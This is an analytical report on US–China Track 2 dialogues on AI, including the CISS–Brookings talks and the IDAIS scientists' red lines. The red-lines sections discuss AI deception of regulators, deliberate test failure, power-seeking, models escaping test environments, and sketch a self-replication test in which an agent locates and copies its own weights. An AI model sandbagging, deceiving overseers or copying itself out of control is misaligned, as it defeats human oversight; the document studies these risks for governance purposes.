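At a public Brookings webinar in January 2025, *How will artificial intelligence impact security relations* (2025), Xiao Qian, the deputy director of CISS, described how the dialogue began. In July 2019 her centre held a special session on AI at the World Peace Forum, Tsinghua's annual security conference. Afterwards, people from Brookings proposed a US–China dialogue on AI and national security to a former Chinese vice foreign minister, apparently Fu Ying. The first round was that October. Fu Ying's support probably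 protected the project, since a Chinese professor who discusses weapons with former Pentagon officials takes a political risk.

Chris Meserole, who helped start the dialogue at Brookings, said at the same webinar that the Americans feared an arms race. AlphaGo, a program that beat the best human players of the board game Go, had convinced many people that AI was advancing faster than expected. The US and Chinese governments distrusted each other and had few ways to discuss AI. Meserole and his colleagues also thought that norms on nuclear weapons had begun between two powers and spread to other countries, and they hoped norms on AI would develop the same way.

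Colin Kahl, the Pentagon's under secretary for policy in the Biden administration, has led the American delegation in recent years. Other American participants include Jacquelyn Schneider, who runs war games at Stanford's Hoover Institution, and David Edelman, a former government official. On the Chinese side, Xiao works with her CISS colleagues Sun Chenghao and Dong Ting and with professors elsewhere, such as Lu Chuanying of Tongji University in Shanghai. She said she could call on nearly 30 experts in China, who meet among themselves between rounds.

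The Berggruen Institute and Andrew Forrest's Minderoo Foundation have funded the dialogue, according to Ryan Hass and Kahl in Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue* (April 2024). The two teams usually meet in a third country but met by video during the pandemic. They had completed 14 rounds by June 2026.

The talks are private, and for the first few years the teams published nothing. Meserole thinks this eased the pressure. He gives almost as much credit to dinners and side conversations, because people who already knew each other could continue by video when travel stopped. Outsiders have no record of who said what, so they depend on the papers the two sides now publish and on the recollections of participants, nearly all of whom think the project has been worthwhile.

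### Memos and war games

Before the early rounds, each team wrote memos explaining how it understood the agenda topics. Meserole found the memos on how AI systems fail most useful. If American officers believe that the Chinese do not understand these failures and will deploy unsafe systems anyway, they have a reason to cut corners themselves, and Chinese officers can reason the same way. After reading the memos, neither team could claim that the other was ignorant of the dangers. Meserole believes this helped his side argue against people who wanted to rush military AI into service, though he gave no example of a delayed programme.

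The teams also used war games. Schneider began with short hypothetical cases and later moved to games in which Chinese and American participants played on the same team. The subjects included disinformation, accidents with AI-enabled conventional weapons, and the use of AI in a nuclear crisis. She wrote her scenarios so that nobody could tell which country had caused the accident. Players could then discuss how to stop a crisis without defending their own government.

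The two sides took turns proposing scenarios, which is the clearest evidence of how they choose topics. According to Schneider, the differences between the American and Chinese proposals showed what each side feared most, but she did not describe those differences.

Lu recalled that almost everyone in the games insisted on keeping humans in control. AI gave commanders more information more quickly, but it also added uncertainty that could lead to escalation. He said international rules on cyberattacks had suffered because states could not verify each other's behaviour and accused each other of breaking the rules. He thought AI safety was more promising because it was more technical and nobody wanted to lose control of the technology.

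The participants disagreed about artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or surpasses human thinking in every area. Hass, who moderated the webinar, had the impression that the Chinese team was more sceptical about how soon it would arrive. Lu said he did not believe the current technical approach would lead to AGI. Dong Ting suggested that Chinese thinkers see intelligence as built up through experience, and that Chinese start-ups have to make money sooner than American ones. Xiao added that scientists in China were arguing fiercely about the question.

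This was in January 2025, and models have improved a great deal since then. But the disagreement affects how Chinese experts respond to proposals for a slowdown, because someone who doubts that AGI is near has less reason to slow down. Lu's paper in the June 2026 CISS report still contrasts an American focus on ever more capable models with a Chinese effort to spread AI through the economy. If Chinese officials share that view, they may see a dangerous race to AGI as mainly an American problem.

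### Two glossaries

The CISS and Brookings teams noticed early on that they used the same words differently. Xiao said they were encouraged by the five recognised nuclear powers, which published a glossary of nuclear terms in 2022 after ten years of difficult discussions. The teams set up a working group on terminology and released their first AI glossaries in August 2024.

The Chinese and American experts each wrote their own glossary and did not try to merge the two. An agreed definition might have hidden a disagreement behind a vague phrase. The American glossary, Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* (2024), draws on US government publications where it can, but its definitions are not official. At the Munich round in February 2025, the two sides proposed 20 terms related to AI risk, and each then defined nine of them, according to CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial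 Intelligence Risks (Part I)* (2025).

The term "loss of control" illustrates why the two sides worked on definitions. The American glossary defines it as a situation in which humans cannot direct or oversee an AI system. Possible causes include deception, self-improvement and self-replication by the system. CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025) starts from the ordinary meaning of "control", because the Chinese experts found no established definition in Chinese writing on AI. Its definition covers both humans losing the ability to manage a system and the system itself failing to operate according to set rules or human wishes.

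Suppose a patrol drone misreads its position and flies across a border, and its operator notices and steers it back a minute later. This could count as a loss of control under the second part of the Chinese definition, because the drone did not follow its rules, but not under the American definition, because the operator could still direct it. If the two governments agreed to report every loss of control, they would expect different numbers of reports, and each might accuse the other of hiding incidents or raising false alarms.

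Some of the American definitions are themselves unusual. "Existential risk" usually refers to human extinction or something close to it. The Brookings experts set the threshold at permanent harm to at least 20% of the world's population, or the immediate loss of at least half of the world's infrastructure or livable environment. A Chinese reader who knew only the usual meaning would misunderstand an American paper that used the Brookings definition.

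### The 2026 report and its American counterparts

CISS dated its latest report June 2026 and posted it on 18 August. It contains five papers that draw on the dialogue, all by Chinese authors and with no American replies. The two sides respond to each other in a separate publication. In *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, Melanie Sisson, a member of the American delegation, proposed a way to decide which military AI risks to tackle first, and Kahl, Sun and Xiao each wrote a response.

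Sisson divides an AI-related military crisis into four phases: a technical failure or government decision starts it, the military system acts, the action causes damage, and the injured state responds. Governments could rank the dangers by probability and seriousness, by the number of scenarios they can foresee, or by how soon a technology will be ready for use. She concedes that nobody can estimate the probabilities. Sun would start with technologies close to deployment and monitor the rest, since an immature technology might come into use suddenly.

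The most developed recommendation in the 2026 report is a line of communication for AI incidents. In his paper, Qi Haotian of Peking University argues that it should have a small job. The people at each end would not try to resolve the crisis or settle who was to blame. They would establish whether a dangerous anomaly was real, whether someone had faked it, and whether it was spreading. Qi lists what they could exchange quickly:

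- when the incident happened and which sector it affected;
- how confident each side was about who or what had caused it;
- any signs that someone had faked the evidence;
- the steps under way to contain it.

This would be useful if one country's military networks started to fail and its commanders suspected an attack. A quick message from the other country that its own systems were failing in the same way might persuade them to wait. But they would have to believe the message, and a state that had launched an attack could send the same one.

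Kahl's proposals deal with part of this problem. He also wants the two countries to set standard procedures for cases in which military AI causes unintended effects, and to classify types of failure in advance. Both governments would promise never to use AI to imitate each other's official communications, and would agree on ways to verify a voice or text. Kahl pays more attention than Qi to whether callers could trust the line, though Qi's plan is more specific about what they would say.

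Dong Ting applies similar reasoning to disinformation. A fake video can cause public anger and diplomatic protests within hours, but experts may need days or weeks to prove that it is fake. She proposes that the US and Chinese governments take a few hours to consult before they respond politically to a major incident involving AI-generated content. Her model is the hotline that Washington and Moscow agreed to set up the year after the Cuban missile crisis. During the crisis, the Americans had needed nearly twelve hours to receive and decode one message from the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev.

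Dong also wants Chinese and American technical standards to be compatible, so that a label showing where an image came from can be read in both countries. Hass and Kahl had asked in 2024 how governments should label AI-generated media and which channels they should use when a deepfake from one country spreads in the other. Dong's third suggestion is that each country publish more authoritative material, so that AI models have reliable sources on US–China issues. This is more awkward because each government would decide what counted as authoritative, and their documents would contradict each other in a dispute over Taiwan.

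Sun wants to build on the two presidents' 2024 understanding that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. He would ask Britain, France and Russia to adopt the same principle. He would also have experts examine the steps of deploying and using nuclear weapons to find out where AI would be dangerous. He considers a complete ban on AI in nuclear command systems unrealistic. Kahl suggests adding a promise by each country not to use AI to interfere with the other's nuclear command and communications, which would address American and Chinese fears of being blinded in a crisis.

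The two sides differ mainly on trust. In her response to Sisson, Xiao writes that rebuilding basic mutual trust is "the only viable path forward", and she attributes its absence to American export controls and talk of "winning the AI race". Kahl wants measures that would be worth taking even if relations stayed bad. In a July 2026 Brookings podcast, Edelman said that the dialogue itself rested on mutual interest because the governments did not trust each other. The gap may be narrowing. *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, September 2026) calls in its full title for practical cooperation alongside competition.

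Participants on both sides talk about restraint, but they propose openness measures that would do little to slow either country's development of military AI. In his response to Sisson, Sun asks for "arms race restraint" and suggests advance notice of deployments, reports after operations and joint crisis simulations. Kahl asks for notice of military exercises involving AI. In his paper, Qi explains that neither goes further because he thinks neither country is willing or likely to give up an advantage in military AI on its own initiative. Kahl adds that inspection would be difficult because AI is software. An inspector looking at a drone or satellite could hardly tell whether it used AI, and allowing a closer inspection could expose military secrets. Verifying a limit on the development of military AI would be at least as hard.

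### Did the dialogue influence the nuclear statement?

Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in Lima in November 2024 that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Participants in the dialogue mention this achievement most often, and the dates at first seem to support their case strongly.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| October 2019 | CISS and Brookings hold their first round |
| November 2023 | Biden and Xi endorse government talks on AI |
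| April 2024 | Hass and Kahl report that the two teams agree humans must control the final decision to use nuclear weapons |
| May 2024 | American and Chinese officials meet in Geneva |
| August 2024 | The two teams release their first glossaries |
| November 2024 | Biden and Xi agree on human control |

The teams had published the principle seven months before the presidents adopted it. It could plausibly have reached both governments through them, since Kahl had recently left a senior post at the Pentagon and CISS did research for the Foreign Ministry.

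At the January 2025 webinar, Kahl said only that the principle had emerged as an area of agreement in the dialogue and that he was proud the presidents had endorsed it. Forrest, whose foundation helped pay for the work, went further and traced the progress on nuclear weapons to the publication of a common glossary. The glossaries came out in August, so they cannot explain how the teams reached their own agreement, which they had announced in April. The glossaries may have helped officials later in the year, but Forrest offered no evidence of this.

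The governments could also have arrived at the principle on their own. A Pentagon directive dating from 2012 deals with human judgment over the use of force by autonomous weapons. Under China's official ethical norms of 2021, AI should always remain under human control. Applying these ideas to nuclear weapons was not a large step. It was also easy to take, because the statement did not require either country to admit inspectors or remove a weapon from service.

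Alternatively, an official in Beijing or Washington may have asked the scholars to try out the idea. The order of events would look the same, with the scholars appearing to lead.

The dialogue had a good opportunity to help with the official talks in Geneva. In April 2024 Hass and Kahl had suggested topics for the officials to discuss. Yet Hass later called the Biden administration's attempt at official talks "shambolic" and said that the two sides had arrived with different expectations about the agenda. He blamed poor diplomatic preparation. Unofficial experts cannot do that preparation for a government, but the episode suggests that years of private understanding do not automatically carry over into official talks.

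Testimony from an official who negotiated the Lima statement or an internal memo that drew on the dialogue would be much better evidence, but neither has come to light. The dialogue may well have shown each government that the other would accept the principle, making it safer to propose. That would be a real contribution, but a much smaller one than inventing the idea or persuading two presidents to adopt it.

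### How companies take part

Diplomats and scholars can agree on human control without knowing how an AI developer would maintain it, but companies have some of that knowledge. Fu Hongyu, who leads the research group of the Chinese technology group Alibaba's technology ethics committee and directs an AI governance centre at the company's research institute, was a guest on CISS's *Can AI Dialogue Rebuild Trust?* (2026), a podcast episode that Xiao hosted in May 2026. The episode discusses the first-hand experience that industry can bring to Track 2 talks. It also considers where the two countries' technology communities might cooperate, including on the safety of frontier models and the governance of open-source AI.

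First-hand experience would help with something like Qi's incident line. A company could explain how quickly it would notice that an AI agent had escaped its test environment, what its logs would record, and who could shut the agent down. Without this information, diplomats might promise to report an incident within an hour when the developer would need a day to understand it.

Fu's posts are in ethics and policy research, so he may know more about Alibaba's rules than about how its engineers train models. His employer also has commercial secrets and an interest in light regulation. Meserole, who now heads the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, gives the American side a similar link to industry. Both men can tell the other participants which measures companies find practical, though some of the measures companies reject as impractical may still be necessary.

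### A dialogue that writes down its agreements

The National Committee on U.S.-China Relations uses a different format for its Track 2 dialogue on the digital economy, which it runs with the China-U.S. Green Fund. The two delegations finish by issuing a single text that both accept, the National Committee's *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue on the Digital Economy* (2025). The eighth round took place in October 2025. Its Chinese delegates included Gong Ke, who spoke at the Hong Kong forum a year later, and several people from the semiconductor industry.

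The recommendations on AI include an agreement between the two countries not to launch cyberattacks on each other's AI data centres or critical infrastructure. The delegates also want leading AI laboratories and safety experts to hold a high-level dialogue on loss of control over AI, protected from changes in US–China relations. They want the two governments to promote red lines for AI safety at the United Nations and invite countries such as Britain, Canada and Singapore to discuss extreme risks.

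The delegates thought uniform safety standards were unrealistic in the near term, so they proposed making the two countries' methods of testing models compatible. A Chinese laboratory could then interpret an American test result, even if the two countries drew different conclusions from it. The delegates also recommended joint research on AI for health care, biotechnology and green technology.

The delegates had the same language problem as the CISS and Brookings teams. The Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security" and, according to the text, does not neatly match what Americans mean by "AI security". The recommendation is for talks on "AI safety and security", which lets the two sides begin without settling the difference.

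The consensus does not specify what the red lines should be, how anyone would check the promise about cyberattacks, or what would happen if a country broke it. Lu's complaint about earlier cyber rules would apply here too. The consensus also makes no recommendations on military uses of AI. The delegates note that AI capabilities are accelerating towards AGI or even superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability), but the norms they propose cover how countries use advanced AI. They suggest no limit on how fast anyone develops it and no test result that would require a developer to stop.

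The text came out eleven months before Amodei's appeal, so it does not show how the delegates would have answered him. Their subject also helps to explain the omission, since people trying to remove restrictions are unlikely to propose a large new one. They had come to discuss trade and technology, and much of the text is about how the two governments could interfere less in business. It recommends easier permits for chips without national security uses, and trials of Chinese robots in American factories.

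A joint text is easier for an official to use than two separate glossaries, because it shows at once what people from both countries can accept. But every delegate has to accept every sentence, which encourages vague wording and leaves disagreements out. The CISS and Brookings teams say they deliberately avoided the lowest common denominator. With their method, readers can see that Xiao and Kahl disagree about trust, but officials have to work out a compromise themselves.

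### The argument over whether the talks matter

Critics of Track 2 say that its participants have no power to decide anything. Hass said in the July 2026 podcast that he had heard such doubts both inside and outside government. Edelman replied that the talks are about ideas rather than policies, and that governments can deny any connection with them. He added that officials have no time for a hundred hours of discussion or a fifty-page study of each issue, so they rely on outsiders for some of their ideas. Hass said that some meetings seemed to achieve nothing, while others made considerable progress.

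Speakers on the CISS podcast spent about six minutes on the charge that Track 2 is empty talk. They argued that the talks make each country's policy more predictable and help the two sides develop a shared vocabulary, and that keeping a channel open may itself reduce risk. This argument has some merit, since the glossaries exist and the governments went more than two years without official talks on AI. But if keeping the channel open counts as success, the dialogue can hardly fail. All the guests had long experience of Track 2, and the host helps to run the dialogue, so listeners did not hear from a committed sceptic.

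In *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* (2026), a runner-up in China Focus' annual essay contest, Yaqi Li supports the talks but argues that their results rarely reach policymakers. Li, who has held research posts at Fudan University, writes that private foundations fund dialogues about safety in the United States, while security think tanks focused on competition with China have more influence in Washington. Chinese experts are closer to their government, so their work is more likely to reach it, but that closeness makes their American counterparts wonder whether a Chinese co-author is giving her own opinion or the official one.

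Kahl is a partial exception to Li's account, since he has worked in both American worlds. But he served under Biden, and his access probably shrank when Trump returned to office. An American delegation of mostly former officials may lose many of its connections when the administration changes, whereas CISS has worked under the same leadership throughout.

Li proposes that both countries appoint people to carry definitions from the dialogues to the bodies that write technical standards, the National Institute of Standards and Technology in the United States and TC260 in China. He may overestimate how ready the material is, since he praises the glossary's definition of "frontier model" but the American glossary has no entry for that term. His proposal would still make the dialogues' influence easier to trace, because a phrase that moved from a glossary into a published standard would leave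 a record. Currently, a government can borrow an idea from the dialogues without admitting it, which makes the talks safer for officials to use but means that participants can rarely prove their critics wrong.

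## The International Dialogues on AI Safety: scientists agree on red lines

The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) are a series of meetings at which Chinese and Western scientists write a joint public statement about the dangers of advanced AI. The CISS and Brookings teams mainly discuss how two governments should behave in a crisis. The IDAIS participants have gone further by listing things that no AI system should be able to do, and some of their proposals would make a developer stop work until it had shown its system was safe.

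### Who organises the meetings and who signs

Yoshua Bengio, Andrew Yao, Stuart Russell and Zhang Ya-Qin convened the first meeting in October 2023. Bengio and Yao have both won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science. Russell works at the University of California, Berkeley. Zhang, the former Baidu president, works at Tsinghua, as does Yao.

FAR.AI organised that meeting with Russell's research centre and the Ditchley Foundation, according to its own *Leading Scientists Call for Global Action at International Dialogue on AI Safety* (2023). Fynn Heide and Conor McGurk, who helped develop the meeting, later founded the Safe AI Forum, which now runs the series. The forum started as a FAR.AI project and became independent in late 2024, as FAR.AI explains in *Advancing global action to minimize extreme AI risks*. It takes no money from corporate AI laboratories, according to FAR.AI's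 *International Dialogues on AI Safety*, which does not name the forum's donors.

The partners and the number of Chinese signatories have changed between meetings. The counts below come from two slightly different lists, FAR.AI's and the one in IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks*. For example, only FAR.AI's list includes Zhang Ya-Qin among the Venice signatories.

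| Meeting | Partners | Signatories working in China |
|---|---|---|
| Ditchley Park, near Oxford, October 2023 | Russell's centre, FAR.AI, Ditchley Foundation | 4 |
| Beijing, March 2024 | Beijing Academy of AI | 13 |
| Venice, September 2024 | Berggruen Institute | 12 |
| Shanghai, July 2025 | Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, Shanghai AI Laboratory | 15 |
| London, April 2026 | Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative | At least 2 (Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin) |

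Many of the Chinese signatories are not independent academics. Fu Ying, the former vice minister, and Xue Lan, who chairs the national expert committee, signed in Beijing, Venice and Shanghai. Zhang Peng, chief executive of the developer Zhipu AI (now Z.AI), and Li Hang, head of research at ByteDance, signed in Beijing. The Shanghai signatories included Brian Tse of Concordia AI and two staff members of CAICT, an institute under the industry ministry. Nobody from Alibaba, Tencent or DeepSeek appears on the lists for the first four meetings.

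The scientists draft each statement during the meeting. In Beijing, they spent the first day discussing technical and regulatory questions and ended it by agreeing on a text. On the second day they presented it to senior Chinese officials and chief executives, and the officials "expressed enthusiasm", according to FAR.AI's *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024). The Venice and Shanghai meetings followed a similar order. This sequence suggests that officials did not edit the text, although Fu Ying could have warned the others about wording that Beijing would dislike.

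The organisers publish the statements in English and Chinese, and the two versions do not always match. The English text from London refers to "trillions of dollars and millions of lives", while the official Chinese translation refers to hundreds of billions of dollars and tens of millions of lives.

### From Ditchley to London

At Ditchley Park the scientists wrote that AI might pose an existential risk within decades. CHAI, Russell's centre, published the full text in *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023). The scientists asked governments to register models above a certain level of capability, including copies of open-source models, and to monitor large data centres and track AI incidents. Developers would submit to independent audits, give the authorities their risk assessments and spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety.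 The scientists also wanted red lines, though they did not specify what these should be. Any system that crossed one would be shut down immediately, along with every copy.

They did so five months later in Beijing. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) also extended registration to large training runs, so that a government would know about a powerful model before it was finished. Developers would have to show that their systems would not cross the lines, for example through tests or mathematical proofs. Countries' access to global markets would depend on an international audit of their AI rules.

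IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024), agreed in Venice, would require developers to make a "safety case" before deploying a model above a set level of capability. A safety case is a quantitative analysis that would convince other scientists that the system's design is safe, like those engineers write in other dangerous industries. The scientists also proposed early-warning thresholds below the red lines and an international body where national safety authorities would prepare for emergencies. They wanted research into verification, including mechanisms built into AI chips, so that one state could eventually check another's safety claims.

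The Shanghai meeting concentrated on deception. In Beijing, the scientists had treated it as a danger to prevent, but by July 2025 they believed some existing systems had the ability and the tendency to undermine their creators' safety efforts. According to the organisers' summary, they asked for safety evaluations before release, monitoring afterwards, and global red lines that an international body could help to verify. They also urged researchers to design systems that are safe from the start, so that developers would not have to add protections later.

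The London statement shifts the emphasis to criminals, terrorists and lone individuals who could use AI for cyberattacks or to make biological weapons. Tsinghua published it in both languages in *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026). The scientists predicted that groups with minimal resources would gain some state-level cyberattack abilities within a year. They asked governments to protect critical infrastructure, develop their own capacity to test models, and require companies that make synthetic DNA to screen orders. They asked developers to give trusted defenders early access to powerful models and to filter dangerous biological data out of the training material for open-weight models. For the first time, they said the United States and China had a particular responsibility to coordinate.

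Some of the earlier demands are missing from the London text. The scientists did not use the term "red line", and they mentioned loss of control only as a future risk. The spending target had weakened from a third of research budgets at Ditchley and in Beijing to "a significant fraction" of global spending in Venice, and then to an unspecified "sustained investment" in London. The scientists may have narrowed their agenda for the reason they gave, that the cyber threat had become urgent. Criminals are also an easier subject for the US and Chinese governments, because neither has to admit that its own developers are the problem.

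### The five red lines

The first Beijing red line, on autonomous replication and improvement, rules out any AI system that could copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help. It also covers an AI system that builds a different system of similar or greater ability, which makes it close to a rule against recursive self-improvement. But a laboratory could let AI do nearly all of its research and still comply, provided that people approved and helped with each step. The rule would therefore do little to slow a company whose managers wanted to go faster.

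The next red line, on power-seeking, prohibits AI systems from acting to "unduly" increase their power and influence. An AI agent that gives itself administrator rights to finish a task sooner has increased its power, but many engineers would call that a bug. The scientists did not explain who would decide when an increase was undue.

The scientists also ruled out systems that substantially help people design weapons of mass destruction or break the conventions on biological and chemical weapons. The word "substantially" is hard to interpret. By 2026 they thought frontier systems were outperforming experts with doctorates at troubleshooting laboratory work and could help novices with some of its steps, but they did not say whether that amounted to substantial help.

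Under the cyber line, no system should be able to carry out attacks on its own that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm. Models have probably come closer to crossing this line than any other. The London signatories wrote that frontier systems could find and exploit weaknesses in every major operating system and browser. In October 2026, the news report *Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards* (2026) described models that had escaped poorly secured test environments and compromised outside systems. Whether any of these models crossed the line depends on how much damage counts as serious, and the Beijing statement gives no figure.

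The last red line is deception, defined narrowly. No system should be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it could or would cross one of the other four lines. A chatbot that lies to a customer about a refund would not cross this line, but a model that deliberately and consistently failed tests for cyberattack skills might. The other lines depend on this one because a regulator cannot rely on test results from a system that can fake them.

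### What a tester would have to measure

To test whether a model has crossed the red line on replication, a tester could run it as an agent on a sealed copy of a company's network, tell it to get itself running on another machine, and give it no further help. The agent has to find the files that contain its weights, gain access to a second computer, move the files, install the right software and start the copy. The tester records how often the agent completes the whole sequence and where it fails, and checks that the copied weights are identical to the originals. If the agent has trained a new model instead, the tester gives both models the same ability tests.

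The red line on copying concerns what a system is able to do, so she only has to show that the agent could copy itself without human approval or help. The test can show this even though she told the agent to copy itself, which could be seen as approval. A separate test in which nobody mentions copying would show whether the agent tries it unprompted. The red line on power-seeking would require that kind of test because it concerns how a system acts.

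She also has to choose a pass mark. If the model fails in all 100 runs, she can be 95% confident only that its success rate is below about 3%. That may not be reassuring for a model that thousands of people run every day.

The result of a self-replication test depends heavily on how difficult the task is. An agent based on an open-weight model can download its own weights from the internet, which is routine work for a system administrator. An agent based on a closed model would have to steal its weights from a guarded server. One laboratory could therefore announce that AI had crossed the red line while another, using a harder test, found that AI was still far from it. Shanghai AI Laboratory's 2025 finding that no model was in the red zone for self-replication also depends on how difficult its test was.

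The Beijing signatories recognised that these measurements did not exist yet and asked for methods to be ready before systems approached the red lines. Agreeing on the five red lines was easier than developing these methods. Some Chinese analysts, including at CICIR, argue against fixed red lines altogether.

### Conditional halts, but no coordinated slowdown

The Ditchley, Beijing, Venice and London statements do not include a request for all developers to pause or slow down together, and neither does the organisers' summary of the Shanghai statement. The closest proposals would stop one developer under certain conditions.

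The Ditchley signatories wanted developers of the most advanced models to satisfy regulators during training as well as before release. Russell said at the time that developers who could not demonstrate safety "cannot build or deploy their systems. Full stop." In the English version of the statement, developers "should" demonstrate to regulators' satisfaction that their systems will not cross the lines, while in the slightly stricter Chinese version, they must prove this to obtain the regulator's approval, which sounds like a licence. Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin, Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Zhang HongJiang of the Beijing Academy of AI signed the statement.

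The Venice statement contains the clearest conditional halt to training. For models above an early-warning threshold, states could require independent experts to approve the safety case "prior to further training or deployment". A developer without approval would have to stop training, even if approved competitors continued. The four Chinese signatories from Ditchley, including Zhang Ya-Qin, signed again in Venice. So did Fu Ying, Xue Lan, Wang Zhongyuan of the Beijing Academy of AI, Tang Jie of Zhipu, Yang Yaodong of Peking University, He Tianxing of Tsinghua, and Lu Chaochao and Yang Chao of Shanghai AI Laboratory.

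This proposal could have a larger effect than its wording suggests. The same signatories wrote that the science needed to control such advanced systems did not yet exist. If so, perhaps no frontier developer could produce a convincing safety case, and a strict regulator would have to stop them all. But the scientists wrote only that states "could" require approval, and they did not specify the thresholds. In the longer term, they also wanted an international regime to prevent the development of models that could cause a global catastrophe. This would restrict those models more than a slowdown would, but the scientists gave no date for it.

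The London signatories asked for less. They wanted a legal agreement, in place of purely voluntary promises, that would require testing and a delayed release for a model with dangerous cyber skills, so that others had time to fix weaknesses in their software. The developer could keep training a more powerful model during the delay.

A consensus text can be milder than its signatories' views. Max Tegmark signed at Ditchley and in Shanghai. In March 2023, his Future of Life Institute had published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, which MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) cites. At least one participant had therefore publicly supported a pause before the first meeting, but the group did not adopt that position. It is unclear from the published accounts whether anyone proposed it or who objected.

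### Chinese names on other public calls

Some of the same people have backed appeals outside the series. Yao was one of 25 co-authors of a paper that urged governments to set up well-funded, fast-acting bodies to oversee AI, according to the University of Oxford's *World leaders still need to wake up to AI risks*. The *Individual Signatories* page of the Global Call for AI Red Lines lists Tang Jie and Tse among the first signatories, and Zeng Yi supported the call publicly. The call asks governments to agree on red lines by the end of 2026 and enforce them. It suggests examples but no fixed list, according to Wikipedia's *Global call for AI red lines*, so signing does not commit a signatory from Z.AI to any particular limit on the company's models.

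A statement on superintelligence in October 2025 went much further than the Venice proposal, calling for a moratorium on AI systems more intelligent than humans. More than 800 people signed it on release, according to Nation Thailand's *Over 800 global tech leaders urge halt to development of superintelligent AI* (2025). The Venice proposal would let a developer continue once experts had accepted its evidence, while the moratorium would stop every developer from working towards superintelligence, including one that believed it had solved the safety problem. A Chinese scientist's signature on an IDAIS statement is therefore not evidence that they support the moratorium.

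The appeal of October 2026 is closer to the London statement. About 400 scientists from 34 countries, including Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, another Turing Award winner, called for an international body to set containment standards and keep a register of serious incidents. The news report names no Chinese signatories. The scientists wanted developers to keep models capable of cyberattacks disconnected from outside networks at first, but did not ask them to build such models more slowly.

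### What China took up

The strongest case for IDAIS influence is the framework for developers from Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI. Its red lines overlap with the Beijing list, and its yellow lines work like the Venice early-warning thresholds. Two of the laboratory's researchers had signed in Venice, and Tse signed in Shanghai in the month the framework came out, so they certainly knew the IDAIS proposals. But the Venice signatories said their thresholds built on companies' voluntary policies for scaling up AI responsibly, and the laboratory's researchers also drew on such policies. The two documents could be similar because both borrowed from companies such as Anthropic.

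The dialogues may also have influenced a Chinese industry framework. On 26 July 2025, the day after the Shanghai dialogue ended, the head of CAICT led the release of new safety commitments for Chinese companies. The framework added the prevention of frontier AI risks to an earlier version, according to 汪 (2025), in *《中国人工智能安全承诺框架》发布*. Two CAICT staff members had just signed the IDAIS statement. With only a day between the two events, the drafters must have agreed on most of the framework before the scientists finished their statement. Earlier dialogues may have contributed, or the same small group of experts may have brought similar ideas to both documents.

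Some Chinese government texts resemble the dialogues' statements, but it is hard to show that the statements influenced them. The 2025 edition of China's AI Safety Governance Framework covered loss of control and weapons of mass destruction, a year and a half after the Beijing statement. By then, Chinese officials could have encountered these subjects at the international summits, in foreign companies' policies or in their own scientists' work. Some of the ideas also predate the dialogues. In July 2023, three months before the scientists at Ditchley called for rapid shut-down procedures, China's ambassador to the United Nations told the Security Council that humanity needed the ability "to press the stop button at critical moments", as MIRI records.

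Xi Jinping spoke publicly about loss of control over AI in July 2026, apparently for the first time. Contributors to the *Forum* of DigiChina, a Stanford University project, doubt that he meant what the IDAIS scientists mean by the phrase. The day before his speech, an essay in the Party's main theoretical journal suggested a wider concern with preserving human judgment and power in an age of AI. Xi did distinguish "inherent" risks, which could refer to faults in the models themselves, from secondary ones. But his use of the same phrase is weak evidence that Chinese leaders have accepted the scientists' argument.

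### The objection that the statements bind nobody

The signatories speak only for themselves. Li Hang's signature does not commit ByteDance to anything, and Xue Lan cannot promise that a ministry will register training runs. No institution checks whether signatories' employers follow the statements, and a researcher can sign one while working at a laboratory that ignores it. A signature also may not reflect what someone thinks in private. Futurism criticised the Venice statement for being vague about the risks, which makes it easier to sign.

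After the Venice meeting, Zhang Ya-Qin said that many governments, "including China", had used the statements as a credible reference when writing policies and regulations (FAR.AI, *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks*, 2024). His claim deserves some weight because he knows the Chinese system well. But he is a founder of the dialogues, and he did not name any regulation or official that had used the statements. Even one draft rule that cited the Beijing red lines would be more convincing.

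The Carnegie Endowment (2024) makes a different case for the statements, arguing that Britain and China could act on the scientists' proposals without strengthening China's military or revealing what either side's systems can do. Officials who distrust each other could therefore use the proposals as a starting point. Carnegie's president had signed the Venice statement a month earlier, so the analysis was not detached. The argument fits some proposals better than others. Two governments can agree to report incidents without revealing much, but inspecting each other's training runs would expose a lot, which is why the scientists wanted research into verification methods that protect secrets.

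Chinese officials evidently tolerate the IDAIS statements. CAICT's staff would be unlikely to sign a statement that their ministry strongly opposed, and Tsinghua publicised the London declaration on its own websites. Tsinghua's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) names Yao and Zhang among the signatories. This tolerance makes it safer for other experts to discuss loss of control, but the government gives up very little by allowing the statements as long as nobody asks it to enforce a red line.

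Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* likened the Venice meeting to the 1955 appeal on nuclear weapons by Albert Einstein and the philosopher Bertrand Russell. Noema belongs to the Berggruen Institute, which co-hosted the meeting. Like the IDAIS statements, the 1955 appeal was not binding, but it helped to start decades of contact between Soviet and Western scientists. The first treaty restricting nuclear tests came eight years after the appeal, whereas the IDAIS scientists in London said governments had about a year to prepare for the cyberattacks they expected.

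## The China AI Safety and Development Association and the company safety commitments

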